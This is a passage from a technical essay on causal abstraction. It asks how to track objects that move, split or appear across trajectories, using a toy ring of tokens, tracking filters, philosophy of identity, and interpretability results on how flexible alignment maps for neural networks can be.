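| Missed targets | 44.2 | 74.7 |
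| False targets | 18.7 | 40.5 |
| Total | 52.0–58.4 | 91.1 |

The ranges depend on how many recent steps their filter estimated jointly. In its simplest version, their filter did the same calculations while running as the labelled filter, so the difference in results came from how each produced its estimates. The labelled filter reported its best guess at each step, while theirs waited until the end and took whole trajectories from its best overall hypothesis. Its better result therefore used later evidence to correct earlier positions, which an adapted map can't do. Switched tracks also made up only a small part of either filter's error.

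Vo, Vo and colleagues (2024) argue in *An Overview of Multi-Object Estimation via Labeled Random Finite Set* that labels belong in the state, though they agree that a history of unlabelled states may not determine the trajectories. A tracker can't recompute an ever-growing history at each step, so it has to work in short time windows, and it needs labels to join a trajectory in one window to its continuation in the next. Labels also let an object leave and come back, and let two objects have exactly the same state. Without labels, two tokens at site 3 become one, because a set can't contain the same element twice. García-Fernández and colleagues avoid this case by assuming that no two targets ever share a state.

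Neither method can recover which target is which after identical targets merge. If two planes come close and then separate, either method can at best give a probability that they switched.

Some targets split. *Tracking multiple spawning targets using Poisson multi-Bernoulli mixtures* (2021) represents each original target and its descendants as a tree, with a new branch for every split. The tree shows which later targets came from the original, but not whether any of them is the same object as the original.

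### Development and division

The psychologist Kurt Lewin introduced the term *genidentity* in 1922 for the relation between successive phases of one thing. On this view, an acorn and an oak are phases of one thing because the oak developed from the acorn, not because they share properties. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later distinguished the genidentity of material objects, such as stones, from that of things like waves, which continue while their material changes. Genidentity is path-by-path identity, and lifting is a simple case of it.

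Identity can't branch even when development does. Suppose one person divides into two, each with all the original's memories and character. If the original were identical to both, the two would be identical to each other, and they aren't. Derek Parfit argued that the original still has what matters in survival, because mental continuity links the original to each of the two, and he concluded that identity is not what matters.

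David Lewis tried to keep both. He treated a person as a series of momentary *stages*, all mentally continuous with one another, to which no further stage could be added without breaking that continuity. After the division, the stages on one branch aren't continuous with those on the other, so no single person contains both branches. The earlier stages form one person with the left branch and another with the right. There were therefore two people all along, and they shared their stages until the division, much as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. As Sider explains in *All the World's a Stage*, Lewis could then hold that being stages of one person and being mentally continuous are the same relation, so there is no need to choose which of them matters.

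It seems odd to count two people before a division, when we see only one. *Survival and Identity*, an exposition of Lewis's paper of the same name, describes a second way of counting. Two people are *identical at a time* if they share their stage at that time, so this method counts one person before the division and two after it. The choice of method affects whether a value map can be adapted. A map that counts by identity at a time depends only on the present, while one that counts in Lewis's strict sense also depends on the future, because whether two people share today's stage depends on whether a division happens later.

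Parfit objected that one of the two, C1, might die soon after the division while C2 lives for many years. Before the division they share a stage, and so share any wish to survive. That stage is mentally continuous with C2's later life, so on Parfit's view it has what matters. Yet C1, who also had the wish, is dead. Lewis replied that a shared stage can't contain a wish about C1 in particular. It can contain at most a wish that "we" survive, which C2's survival could satisfy. This is consistent, but it means nobody can single out one of the two before they divide. A request to keep track of "that one", made while pointing at the person before the division, would have two correct answers.

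We could avoid this by saying that the original stops existing when it divides, but Baber (2015), in *Occasional Identity or Occasional Reference?*, gives a reason to doubt that. If an amoeba lost half its cytoplasm and grew back to full size, it would be the same amoeba. It seems strange for its survival to depend on whether the lost half also lived.

We can apply Lewis's method to the tokens that meet at site 3. Suppose two stages count as continuous whenever the recorded states allow one to have developed from the other. Either token from before the meeting could have become either one after it, so there are four complete series of stages, and all four share the stage at site 3. Counting by identity at a time gives two tokens, then one, then two. This matches the record but leaves open whether the tokens passed through each other or bounced.

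### Pointing to a flower

A flower is harder to follow than a token because its parts change. Wentworth's *Pointing to a Flower* (2020) describes a simulation of a garden that tracks every molecule. A user draws a boundary around one flower at the start, and a program has to find the same flower later. Most of the obvious rules fail because the flower replaces most of its molecules, can move, looks different once it wilts, and may look just like other flowers. Following a connected region of dense matter also fails if someone puts the flower in a bucket of water.

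Wentworth proposes choosing a boundary through space and time together, starting from the one the user drew. For each candidate, we ask how much we would need to know about the inside to predict everything far away outside. If the boundary follows the flower, a short summary of properties such as its outer shape and colour is enough, because the exact arrangement of its cells hardly affects anything far away. But if the boundary stays behind when the flower moves, the same cells are inside at first and outside later, in roughly the same arrangement. The earlier arrangement then helps to predict the later one, so the summary has to include all that detail. The right boundary is one where any small change would make the summary longer. Wentworth adds a penalty for complicated boundaries, to exclude ones that follow individual particles.

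Suppose tokens A and B move randomly and independently from known starting sites. If the boundary follows A, its contents give no information about B. If the boundary jumps to B while the tokens are apart, A's last site inside the boundary helps to predict its next site outside, so the summary must be longer. But if the boundary jumps while the tokens share a site, the probabilities and the summary are the same as if it had stayed with A. The rule therefore seems to pick out one path while the tokens stay apart and to produce a tie when they meet, which is exactly where lifting fails.

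The proposal needs some uncertainty, because if we already know everything, there is nothing left to predict from a statistical summary. Wentworth suggests that in a deterministic world the summary should contain whatever we need to predict the effects of interventions, which would make it a causal abstraction. He doesn't work this out in detail.

One reader thought that people recognise objects as recurring patterns and doubted that Wentworth's very different method would give the same answers. Wentworth replied that recurring patterns are evidence of a stable inner structure, which his method looks for directly. Another reader pointed out that the method would also count things nobody thinks about as objects, such as the flower minus one cell. Wentworth accepted this because a person asked to follow that object could do so. But he thinks there is no natural answer to where a particular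 cubic metre of air is five minutes later.

The same reader observed that people often leave a boundary vague and settle it later. We might count a cell as part of the flower if it goes on to divide, but not if it soon dies. Wentworth's rule can also use later events, because it compares boundaries over the whole run. A program that has to locate the flower during the run would need an adapted version of the rule, and might have to revise its answers.

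Others asked about teleported flowers, ships rebuilt from their old planks, and bacteria that divide. One suggested that the program should answer "not applicable" in such cases. Wentworth expects several boundaries to qualify when an object divides, and sees this as a strength because people also find more than one answer reasonable. Which boundary to use would depend on which distant things we want to predict.

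As a simpler test, Wentworth proposed simulating a wave, which moves and changes shape while the particles in it are replaced. A single wave would test whether the method can follow an object as its material changes. Two waves might be less decisive, because if they are mirror images and meet head-on, the water moves in exactly the same way whether we describe them as passing through each other or bouncing apart.

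## Which consistency conditions fail when variables appear or vanish along a trajectory?

The ring has held the same two tokens throughout, so the coarse model could list its variables in advance. A splitter at site 0 changes this. As before, A starts at site 0 and B at site 3, and coin flips decide the moves for the first three ticks. At tick 4 neither token moves, but if there is a token at site 0, the splitter produces a new token, C, at site 1. From tick 5 on, all the tokens rest or step together.

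| Steps taken by tick 3 | Chance | Occupied sites at tick 4 | A's site | C's site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/8 | {0, 1, 3} | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3/8 | {1, 4} | 1 | none |
| 2 | 3/8 | {2, 5} | 2 | none |
| 3 | 1/8 | {0, 1, 3} | 3 | 1 |

C exists in a quarter of runs. A produces it in half of those runs and B in the other half. The old token stays where it was and keeps its name, so we don't have to ask which part of a divided object is the original.

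The fine model needs no new variables, because it still records whether each of the six sites is occupied. A value map on histories can still locate every token. The problem is in the coarse model, which needs a variable for C in some runs but not in others.

### What goes wrong

The intervention map $\omega$ must be onto, so every coarse intervention needs a fine one that maps to it. No fine intervention at tick 2 maps to moving C to site 5, because C does not exist then. We could leave that intervention off the coarse list, but moving C at tick 5 is possible in only a quarter of runs, and a fixed list must include it for all runs or for none.

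Fine interventions are no easier to translate. Removing whatever is on site 1 just after tick 4 removes C in 1/4 of runs, A in 3/8, and nothing in the remaining 3/8. The original ring had a similar ambiguity between A and B, which we could avoid with a coarse rule such as "remove A if A is at site 0". Such a rule now has to mention every token that might be on the site, including tokens that may never exist. A more general repair is to give $\omega$ the history as a second input, so that the same fine intervention can be translated differently in different runs.

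The order condition fails when one intervention removes the target of another. Suppose a fine intervention holds the tokens still for the first three ticks, so that A is certain to split, and then moves the new token, C, to site 5 at tick 5. Its translation must include "C is at site 5 at tick 5". If we also switch off the splitter before tick 4, there is no new token to move, and the run ends with two tokens. If the translation still puts C at site 5, consistency fails because the coarse model contains a token that the fine model lacks. If the translation leaves C out, the order condition fails because adding a step to the fine intervention has removed part of its translation.

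The generalised models of Peters and Halpern partly solve this problem. In these models, after intervention $I$, an intervention $J$ is still available only if "$I$, then $J$" was on the original list. A modeller can leave "switch off the splitter, then move C" off the list, so the order condition doesn't apply to it. However, only interventions shorten the list, so "move C" stays on it even if the coin flips prevent the split.

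Consistency also requires two distributions over the same set of outcomes. At tick 5, a run without C gives a pair of positions, with 36 combinations if we allow every one, and a run with C gives a triple, with 216. Pooling these into one set of 252 outcomes lets us check whether two distributions are equal, but not how far apart they are. For that, we also have to decide how a coarse model that gets A and B right but wrongly includes C compares with one that puts A one site off. The radar engineers mentioned earlier counted missed and false targets separately from errors in position, and anyone who wants a single score has to choose a weight for each. We also can't simply compare C's average position in the two models, because the average covers only the runs that contain C, and an intervention can change which runs those are.

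Finally, maps that work over short stretches may not join into one map. Suppose one modeller builds a map for ticks 0 to 3, and another builds a map for tick 3 onwards using only the patterns from those ticks. Each map can follow the tokens correctly over its own stretch. But the pattern at tick 3 is the same after three rests as after three steps, so wherever the second map places A, its placement will conflict with the first map's in some runs.

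Two maps can also agree where they meet without determining whether a variable has returned. Suppose C vanishes at tick 10 and another split produces a token at tick 20. Maps for the times before and after tick 15 agree that there is no C at tick 15, but the later token may or may not be C again.

### A value for "absent"

The obvious fix is to list every object that could exist and give its variables an extra value for when it doesn't. *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning* (Ibeling and Icard, 2019) does this for aircraft on a radar screen when their number is unknown. The model can include a variable for the position of the 77th aircraft, with the value "undefined" if there are fewer than 77. The aim is to answer questions like "if there had been five more aircraft, would two have come dangerously close to each other?" without choosing new variables for each question.

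The list of variables is infinite, so the equations could have more than one solution, as the endless chain of copied values did earlier. Ibeling and Icard prevent this by assigning each variable a whole-number time and letting its equation use only variables with earlier times. This guarantees exactly one solution under every intervention, even when a variable depends on infinitely many earlier ones.

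They also prove that such a model can be written as a simulation program rather than as a list of equations. The program can set each variable only once, and an intervention fixes some values in advance and stops the program from overwriting them. For every computable set of equations, some program gives the same result under every computable intervention. The converse also holds, provided that the program always assigns every variable a value, that influence runs only forward in time, and that fixing a variable at the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else. A program that creates variables only when objects appear therefore doesn't qualify unless it also assigns "undefined" to every variable whose object never appears. The universe is open in the sense that the list of variables is infinite, but the modeller still fixes that list in advance.

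With the infinite list, deciding whether some model satisfies a given statement about interventions is NP-complete, as it is for finite models. But deciding whether one variable influences another in a particular program may be impossible in general, because it involves searching through all possible interventions.

On the ring, we can give A, B and C seven values each, one for each of the six sites and one for "absent". Every outcome then lies in the same set of 343 combinations, so we can compare distributions again. Setting C to "absent" removes its token, and setting C to site 5 moves the token there if it exists or adds one there if it doesn't. With this reading, the intervention has a target even when the splitter is off, and the order condition holds.

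But the token that somebody added may not be C, because it didn't come from the splitter. If somebody adds a token at tick 2 and we call it C, the splitter may still produce another at tick 4. That one now needs a fourth name, although we would have called it C without the added token. The list has to be long enough for every object that any allowed intervention could produce, and we have to decide which entry each new object belongs to.

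### The same object in another trajectory

Any two runs of the ring share a beginning, and tokens A and B both existed then. We can therefore find either one in an alternative run by going back to the moment when the runs diverged and following it forward along the other branch. We can't do this for C if the runs diverged before it appeared.

Suppose the tokens actually took three steps, so B produced C. If they had stayed still, A would have produced a new token on site 1 at tick 4. A coarse model with one variable, C, treats this as the same token, so C would still have existed, while a coarse model with separate variables for A's offspring and B's treats it as a different token, so C would not have existed.

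Both coarse models satisfy consistency. Each computes its values from the same fine histories, and each correctly predicts what happens when the tokens are held still or made to step. The one-variable model is an abstraction of the two-variable model, since we can merge the two kinds of offspring. The models differ only on what counts as the same thing in two runs, and the consistency equation does not test this because it compares distributions over runs without pairing the runs.

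The "absent" value therefore repairs the formalism only if we can also identify the same variable across trajectories. Path-by-path identity determines which later token is A along one trajectory, but not which token in one trajectory is C in another.

### Naming objects by their origin

One answer is to name each object by what produced it. *BLOG* (Milch, Marthi and colleagues, 2005) introduced the BLOG language for probability models of worlds in which the number of objects varies and has no upper limit. *Introduction to BLOG Syntax* (Milch, 2007) gives an example in which an urn holds an unknown number of balls, six on average. Someone draws balls, notes each colour with a 20% chance of error, and puts them back. The model gives a probability that the first two draws were the same ball, even though the number of balls is unknown.

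In the radar example, objects produce other objects. An aircraft may cause a blip at each moment, depending on its position and speed, and the model labels each blip with the aircraft it came from and the time it appeared. False alarms are labeled only with a time. The same method can describe families, where each pair of parents may have children who become parents in turn. Each step adds finitely many objects, but the world may contain infinitely many.

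BLOG defines probabilities but not interventions. Ibeling and Icard's results cover programs like the one for the radar example, so their method of fixing values in advance defines the interventions.

On the ring, C would be "the token that A produced at tick 4" in one case and "the token that B produced at tick 4" in the other. They are therefore different tokens, which settles the question from the last section. These descriptions identify each object in a history without a list of arbitrary names.

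If one step produces two objects, their origins don't distinguish them. Milch requires the model's probabilities to stay the same when we consistently swap such objects, so we can't use the probabilities to tell which object in one run corresponds to which in another.

The larger cost appears when an intervention alters the production itself. Suppose the tokens stay still and the splitter works twice, so A produces C at tick 4 and a second token, D, on the next free site at tick 8. Here are two ways to name them and two interventions:

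| Intervention | Names from parent and time | Names from parent and birth order |
|---|---|---|
| Delay the first split by one tick | C never exists, and a different token appears at tick 5 | C appears one tick late |
| Prevent the first split | C never exists, and D is unaffected | C appears four ticks late, and D never exists |

Most people would probably prefer the second column for the delay and the first column for the prevention. We could try to write a rule that agrees with them in both cases, for instance by allowing only small delays. But we would then have to define "small", and a chain of small delays could still turn C into D.

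Because tokens are named by their origins, the name of any token C produces includes C's name. If names also include times, a one-tick delay at the start renames every later descendant, even if they all end up in the same places.

### Names can change the prediction

So far the choice of names has affected only how we describe an alternative run. It can also affect what happens in the alternative run if we ask how *this* run would have gone, not just how such runs usually go.

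Laurent, Yang and Fontana (2018), in *Counterfactual Resimulation for Causal Analysis of Rule-Based Models*, study this kind of question in simulated chemistry. In their example, an enzyme (the kinase) can bind to another molecule (the substrate) and attach a phosphate to it. The kinase can also gain a phosphate, which makes it stay bound to the substrate longer. In one run, the two molecules bind and separate, the kinase gains a phosphate, they bind again, and the substrate gains its phosphate. They ask whether the substrate would still have gained its phosphate if the kinase had not gained one.

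Laurent and colleagues keep the randomness fixed when they go back to that moment, block the event and run the simulation again. With fresh random numbers, the new run would soon differ from the old one for reasons unrelated to the event. They imagine a bell for each possible event, such as "kinase 4 binds substrate 3", which rings at random times. When a bell rings, its event happens only if the molecules are in the right state. An intervention blocks certain events but doesn't change when the bells ring.

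In the example, the molecules bind the second time whether or not the kinase has its phosphate. Without it, though, the bell for a quick separation matters. The original run doesn't record when that bell rang, because the kinase's phosphate had made a quick separation impossible. If the bell rings three times a second on average and the substrate needed one second, the chance that the molecules stay together is $e^{-3}$, or about 5%. The kinase's phosphate therefore helped by preventing an event that would have got in the way. Laurent and colleagues prove that a chain like this, in which events enable or prevent one another, can explain every event that disappears from the alternative run.

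The method keeps the altered run close to the original. In a test with 10,000 kinases and 10,000 substrates, the original runs had about 160,000 events. Preventing one kinase from gaining a phosphate at the moment it otherwise would have removed 8 events on average and added about 18.

This approach handles missing targets easily, because blocking an event that never becomes possible has no effect. Blocking more events always adds to an intervention, so the order of interventions is clear. But an intervention can only prevent events, so it can't put C on site 5.

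To use the same bells in both runs, we need to match molecules between the runs, so each molecule has a number. In the kinase example no molecule appears or vanishes, so the same numbers work in both runs. An event's bell depends on the rule and on the numbers of the molecules the rule starts from, but this doesn't determine what number a new molecule should get.

On the ring, whether a token survives an intervention can depend on how tokens are numbered. Suppose each number has a bell that makes the token with that number vanish. A and B are numbers 1 and 2, C is 3 and D is 4. Bell 3 rings at tick 9 and bell 4 never rings, so C vanishes and D survives. Now suppose somebody had prevented the first split. If each new token takes the next free number, D becomes number 3 and vanishes at tick 9. If D's number depends on when the splitter produced it, D keeps its own bell and survives.

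Over many runs, the two conventions give the same probabilities, because the bells are independent and equally likely to ring. The consistency equation therefore doesn't distinguish them. The stricter definition in *Continual Causal Abstractions* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) does, because it requires the fine and coarse models to agree for each setting of the noise as well as on average, with a fixed translation from fine noise to coarse noise. Under that definition, a coarse model that named tokens by production time would not be an abstraction of a fine model that numbered them in order, because the two would disagree about D in this run.

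### Storing the links

None of these methods helps to join maps over short stretches. *Towards a Unified Theory of Time-Varying Data* (Bumpus, Fairbanks and colleagues, 2024) addresses that problem using sheaves, which we met as a way to assign trajectories to intervals. Its example is a set of ice cream companies in Venice. There are four in the first year, $a_1$, $a_2$, $b$ and $c$. By the second year, $a_1$ and $a_2$ have merged into $a_*$, $b$ has closed, $c$ has continued and $b'$ has opened. By the third year, $c$ has closed and $c'$ has opened.

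Three lists of names would not show how companies in different years are related, so Bumpus and colleagues also store a set of links for each pair of successive years. One function sends each link to a company in the earlier year, and another sends it to a company in the later year. We can work out longer links by joining shorter ones that meet at the same company. Between the first year and the third there are two, from $a_1$ to $a_*$ and from $a_2$ to $a_*$.

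The yearly sets and the links between neighbouring years provably determine everything else, while the yearly sets alone do not. For $t$ years, this requires $2t-1$ sets and $2(t-1)$ functions. A company that closes and later reopens has no link across the gap, so in this framework it counts as a new company unless the modeller keeps it in the sets while it is closed.

If A splits at tick 4 on the ring, there are three links from tick 3: site 0 to site 0, site 0 to site 1, and site 3 to site 3. Once we know which token is A at tick 3, the links carry that information forward, and a map for the later stretch can take over from an earlier one. The links show that the tokens on sites 0 and 1 both came from A, but not which one *is* A, so we still need the rule that the old token keeps its name.

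Bumpus and colleagues distinguish a *persistent* record, like the one above, from a *cumulative* one, which gathers everything seen so far and merges whatever the links connect. Suppose company A spins off a new company, C, while company B merges into C. The persistent record has links from A to A, from A to C and from B to C. The cumulative record merges all three companies into a single group. Converting it back to a persistent record produces every possible link within the group, including one from B to A that never existed, so a modeller who keeps only the cumulative record can't tell which company came from which.

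The theory describes one trajectory at a time. In *Time-Varying Data as Sheaves*, Leal, Bumpus and colleagues (2026) suggest replacing the line of time with a branching tree to cover several possible futures, but leave this to later research. A tree would connect A in one future to A in another through their shared past, but would not connect the C tokens in two futures if the branches had split before either token appeared.

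### Interventions that come and go

If the list of possible interventions changes with the history, perhaps the definition should include those changes. David Spivak's theory of interacting systems now allows this. It represents a system's interface as a polynomial, an idea that *Poly* (2020) introduced for systems whose mode of interaction can change. For example, a power plant that takes inputs of types $A$ and $B$ and produces an output of type $C$ has the interface $Cy^{AB}$, with the outputs in the coefficient and the inputs in the exponent.

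In earlier versions, the connections between systems could change but each system kept the same interface. Spivak (2026), in *Interactions that reshape the interfaces of the interacting parties*, uses a tree of interfaces, in which the output and input in each round determine the next interface. For example, a stem cell with three receptors might become a neuron with one receptor after one signal, or die after a different one. On the ring, the interface could accept "move A" and "move B" from the start and add "move C" only after a split.

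After every possible sequence of interactions, a map between two such trees sends outputs of the first system to outputs of the second, and inputs of the second back to inputs of the first. If the first system is the fine one, the map summarises fine values as coarse ones and translates coarse interventions into fine ones, as in the downward abstractions of Lorenz and Tull. Spivak describes an organ made from three stem cells. The organ always has one input and one output, but the cells start with nine receptors between them and may lose some, so the map has to supply new connections each time a cell changes.

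This is the closest existing match to what the ring needs, because both the interventions and their translations can depend on the history. But Spivak isn't defining causal abstraction, and a map of this kind can still be a bad translation. If the coarse interface offers "move C" before there is a C, the definition allows the map to translate it as "move A". Ruling that out would require an added condition like consistency. As in the other theories of connected systems, an intervention also has to act through an input that the modeller has provided.

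Zečević and colleagues more modestly propose revising the coarse model when new data contradicts it. They imagine a dietitian who uses total cholesterol to predict heart disease until a sumo wrestler's cholesterol rises and his risk falls. The dietitian then replaces the total with HDL and LDL. Their plan is to find the variable behind the failed prediction, remove it, and search for a better value map. They acknowledge that nobody knows how to search for one efficiently, and that the plan assumes the original data already included HDL and LDL.

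The ring meets that assumption, since its fine record covers all six sites. A modeller could start with A and B, notice a pattern with three occupied sites, and add C. The old model would remain a correct abstraction of the new one, because C doesn't affect how A and B move. The old cholesterol model was wrong, so its conclusions about interventions on total cholesterol don't carry over to the new one. In both cases the revision lengthens the list of variables, but we still have to decide what each variable name refers to in runs that went differently.

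| Condition | How a split breaks it | Possible repair | What the repair leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every coarse intervention has a fine counterpart | Nobody can move C when it doesn't exist | Let the available interventions depend on the history, as Spivak does | A condition that makes the translations correct |
| Each fine intervention has one translation | Clearing site 1 removes C, A or nothing | Give the intervention map the history as well | Whether the history records enough |
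| Translation preserves the order of interventions | Switching off the splitter leaves no C to move | Leave the combination off the list, or allow only interventions that block events | Splits that chance prevents, or interventions that move things |
| Both models' outcomes lie in one set | Some runs have two tokens and others have three | Add the value "absent", as Ibeling and Icard do | Which object in one run is the same as an object in another |
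| Maps over short stretches join into one | Patterns from tick 3 on don't show which token is A | Store the links between moments, as Bumpus and colleagues do | Links between alternative trajectories |

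## How much freedom may the map have, and how are proposed maps tested?

A value map that is allowed to use the whole history can follow Ana's cup, but it can also be far too flexible. In the extreme case, it is a lookup table with a separate entry for every history, and a modeller can choose the entries to fit almost any coarse description.

This problem also appears in a philosophical debate about what it takes for a physical thing to run a program. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary open system, even a rock, implements every finite automaton (a machine with finitely many states and fixed rules for moving between them). Suppose a rock in the sun warms from 20 to 21, 22 and then 23 degrees, and an automaton alternates between states P and Q. If we define P as "20 or 22 degrees" and Q as "21 or 23 degrees", the rock goes through P, Q, P, Q, as the automaton's rules require.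 This method works for any automaton as long as the rock is never in the same state twice. Putnam defended that premise on the grounds that outside influences keep changing the exact state of an open system.

Putnam's problem gets worse when the map is defined on histories instead of states, because the argument no longer needs the premise that the system never repeats a state. Each history is longer than the one before, so no history repeats, even for a rock at a constant temperature.

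David Chalmers replied in 1996 that the map must also hold for trajectories that did not occur. If a cloud had kept the rock at 20 degrees for another hour, the rock would have gone from P to P, which breaks the automaton's rules. But Chalmers saw that this requirement isn't enough, because a rock with a clock and a dial attached can meet it for any automaton without inputs. The clock would have kept running whatever else happened, and a table can translate each pair of clock and dial readings into a state.

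Chalmers also required the map to respect the *parts* of a state. An automaton whose state has 20 yes-or-no parts has more than a million possible states. A table can name each state, but Chalmers's condition requires 20 separate physical parts that affect each other according to the automaton's rules, even after someone changes only one of them.

Constructive abstraction imposes a similar requirement through its separate blocks of variables. Trained neural networks rarely meet this requirement directly because they spread each quantity over many neurons. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* therefore lets the modeller first apply a reversible re-encoding to the variables, as in distributed abstractions, as long as it comes from a class chosen in advance.

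The choice of class matters a great deal. In an example from the same paper, one circuit compares inputs 1 and 2, compares inputs 3 and 4, and then checks whether the two results agree. Another circuit compares inputs 1 and 2 but computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, so no component holds the comparison of 3 and 4. A reversible re-encoding turns the second circuit into the first, because the missing comparison can be worked out from the second circuit's two results. It isn't obvious that the two circuits should count as running the same algorithm.

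### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the class contains every reversible re-encoding, any neural network implements any algorithm for the task it solves. The theorem makes five assumptions:

- There are at most countably many possible inputs, as with text.
- Different inputs always produce different states in every layer.
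- In every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to match the algorithm's variables to neurons in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Here is roughly why these assumptions are enough. Each input produces a different state in a layer, so the input can be recovered from that state, and the map can re-encode the state as a list of the algorithm's intermediate values. When an experimenter swaps one of those values for another, the new combination may be one that no input produces. The map can then assign that combination to any state that makes the network give the output the algorithm requires. The third assumption guarantees that such a state exists.

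Maps on histories satisfy the second assumption automatically, because a history includes its beginning. Trajectories that occur only under interventions can take the place of the unused combinations.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. They measured interchange intervention accuracy, which is how often the network's output matches the algorithm's after an experimenter replaces an intermediate value with the value from another input. One task was to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The score for the natural algorithm fell sharply in the network's third layer with linear maps, but was nearly perfect in every layer with flexible non-linear maps. Even for untrained networks with random weights, the most complex map scored over 80%.

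The second task used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Given a sentence that introduces Juana and Kristi and says that Kristi gave something away, the model should name Juana as the recipient. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. Non-linear maps aligned this algorithm perfectly with *untrained* models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but the most complex map scored nearly 100% at every stage. Linear maps came close to that score only at the end of training.

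An untrained model can't be running the algorithm in any useful sense, so the alignment must come from the map. But alignment failed when the proposed algorithm simply copied the first object. All the maps then scored about 50%, apparently because even the flexible ones were too small. The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that a learned map will work on new inputs. The high scores were on examples held back from training, though, so the maps that achieved them had not just memorised their training data.

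Sutter and colleagues conclude that we have no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity. The theorem doesn't apply to linear maps, but they miss anything that a network stores non-linearly. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that they can also link causally unrelated features into an imitation of the variable a researcher was looking for. More expressive maps increase this risk, and one made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. Finding such an imitation doesn't prove that the real variable is absent, since the network may store it non-linearly. The paper still recommends expressive maps, together with harder tasks, when simple maps fail.

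### Four restrictions on a map from trajectories

What should we require of a map that reads whole trajectories? We can try out four restrictions on the ring of six sites, where a coin decides at each tick whether both tokens rest or step, and the allowed interventions force a rest or a step. Besides the map that follows A, consider four maps that we would want to reject:

- The *one-run table* covers a single recorded run. For each tick of that run, it lists whether an imaginary lamp is on, in whatever order the modeller likes.
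- The *lookahead map* says that a lamp is on whenever the tokens will step at the next tick. In its coarse model, the lamp causes the step.
- The *switching map* follows A up to tick 10 and B afterwards. Its coarse model has one token that jumps across the ring at tick 11.
- The *prime map* reads each step as 1 and each rest as 0, and reports whether the binary number so far is prime. After a step, a rest and a step, the number is 101, or 5, so it reports a prime.

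| Map | Right for every run and allowed intervention? | Adapted? | Same rule at every tick? | Fixed amount of memory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One-run table | No | Yes | No | No |
| Lookahead map | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Switching map | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Prime map | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

As in Chalmers's first point, requiring consistency in every run and under every allowed intervention rules out the one-run table, because it has no entries for runs that went differently.

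The lookahead map passes that test because forcing a step at tick 5 can translate as "turn the lamp on at tick 4". The two models then agree on everything, even though the intervention changes the past in the coarse model. Requiring adaptedness rules out the lookahead map.

The switching map is adapted and makes no false predictions, since its coarse model includes the jump. We can rule it out only by requiring the map to use one rule for all trajectories and all times, with no reference to how many ticks have passed. This requirement matters most when we want to follow an object, because without it "A until tick 10 and then B" counts as an object just as much as A does.

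The prime map turns the ring into a machine that correctly tests any number for primality, and an experimenter can enter new digits by forcing steps and rests. All the arithmetic happens in the map. A limit on memory excludes this map, because no fixed amount of memory can test ever longer numbers as their digits arrive. Requiring a fine intervention that sets only the verdict would also exclude it. But the modeller could satisfy that requirement by allowing extra tokens on the ring and declaring that a third token means "prime", which is much like what happens in Sutter and colleagues' theorem.

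Some wrong maps satisfy all four restrictions. Suppose a map starts A at site 0 and moves it one site *anticlockwise* whenever the tokens step. It passes every column of the table, but after one step it places A at site 5, where there is no token. We can exclude this map by allowing more interventions. If clearing a site should remove whatever is on it, then clearing site 5 should remove A, but the record doesn't change because the site was already empty. The map that follows B passes this test too, as it did the test for openness.

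### Linear maps can't follow a token

Since linear maps are the usual way to limit complexity, it would be convenient if one could follow A. Four runs of six ticks show that none can:

| Run | Occupied sites at ticks 1 to 6 | A's site at tick 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Rest six times | {0,3} {0,3} {0,3} {0,3} {0,3} {0,3} | 0 |
| Step six times | {1,4} {2,5} {0,3} {1,4} {2,5} {0,3} | 0 |
| Rest three times, then step three times | {0,3} {0,3} {0,3} {1,4} {2,5} {0,3} | 3 |
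| Step three times, then rest three times | {1,4} {2,5} {0,3} {0,3} {0,3} {0,3} | 3 |

A linear map gives each site a weight at each tick and adds up the weights of the occupied sites. At every tick, the top two runs contain the same two patterns as the bottom two, so the two pairs of runs must have the same combined total. A linear map therefore cannot locate A, because that would require both totals in one pair to lie above some threshold and both totals in the other pair to lie below it.

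By contrast, a rule that updates one extra bit at each tick gets all four runs right. Limiting a map's memory therefore seems more suitable here than requiring the map to be linear, but it is hard to say how much memory to allow. As we saw, following 100 objects that can move around each other takes 525 bits. A map with that much freedom could fit many false stories to a small system, so a milder form of Sutter and colleagues' dilemma remains.

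A further restriction is to require that a map work under several noise distributions. Suppose a map outputs "A rests" whenever the tokens step and "A advances" whenever they rest. If the coin is fair, these outputs have the right probabilities. If the tokens step 70% of the time, the map outputs an advance only 30% of the time, so testing it with coins of different biases would reveal the error. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras, 2026) proposes a similar requirement, that maps work for a limited set of plausible noise distributions. This is stricter than exact transformation but less strict than uniform transformation.

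The definition is too strict as written, because it pairs every plausible fine distribution with every plausible coarse one. If two coarse distributions lead to different outcomes, no map can match both to the same fine model. The learning method avoids this problem by looking for the map with the smallest worst-case error instead of requiring an exact match.

### Many small pushes, one coarse cause

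In *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models*, Kekić, Schölkopf and Besserve (2023) find maps for systems that run through time, using a method they call Targeted Causal Reduction. They start with one quantity that a scientist wants to explain, the target, and look for a few coarse causes of it. Their interventions are small pushes, which add something to a variable without disconnecting it from its usual causes. For example, pushing a moving ball changes its velocity, but the new velocity still depends on the old one.

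With a single coarse cause $Z$ and a target $Y$, the method learns

$$Z=\sum_k a_kX_k,\qquad \omega(i)=\sum_k w_k i_k,\qquad Y=\alpha Z+\beta+\text{noise}.$$

The $X_k$ are the fine variables at every time step, and $i_k$ is the push on $X_k$. The intervention map $\omega$ turns all the pushes during a run into one push on $Z$. The computer simulates many runs with random pushes and adjusts the weights until the two models' distributions agree as closely as possible, on average over the pushes.

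The two sets of weights can be very different. In a chain where $X_1$ affects $X_2$, $X_2$ affects $X_3$ and $X_3$ affects the target, each with strength 1, $Z$ is $X_3$ because every influence on the target passes through it. But an equal push on any of the three variables changes the target by the same amount, so $\omega$ weights them equally.

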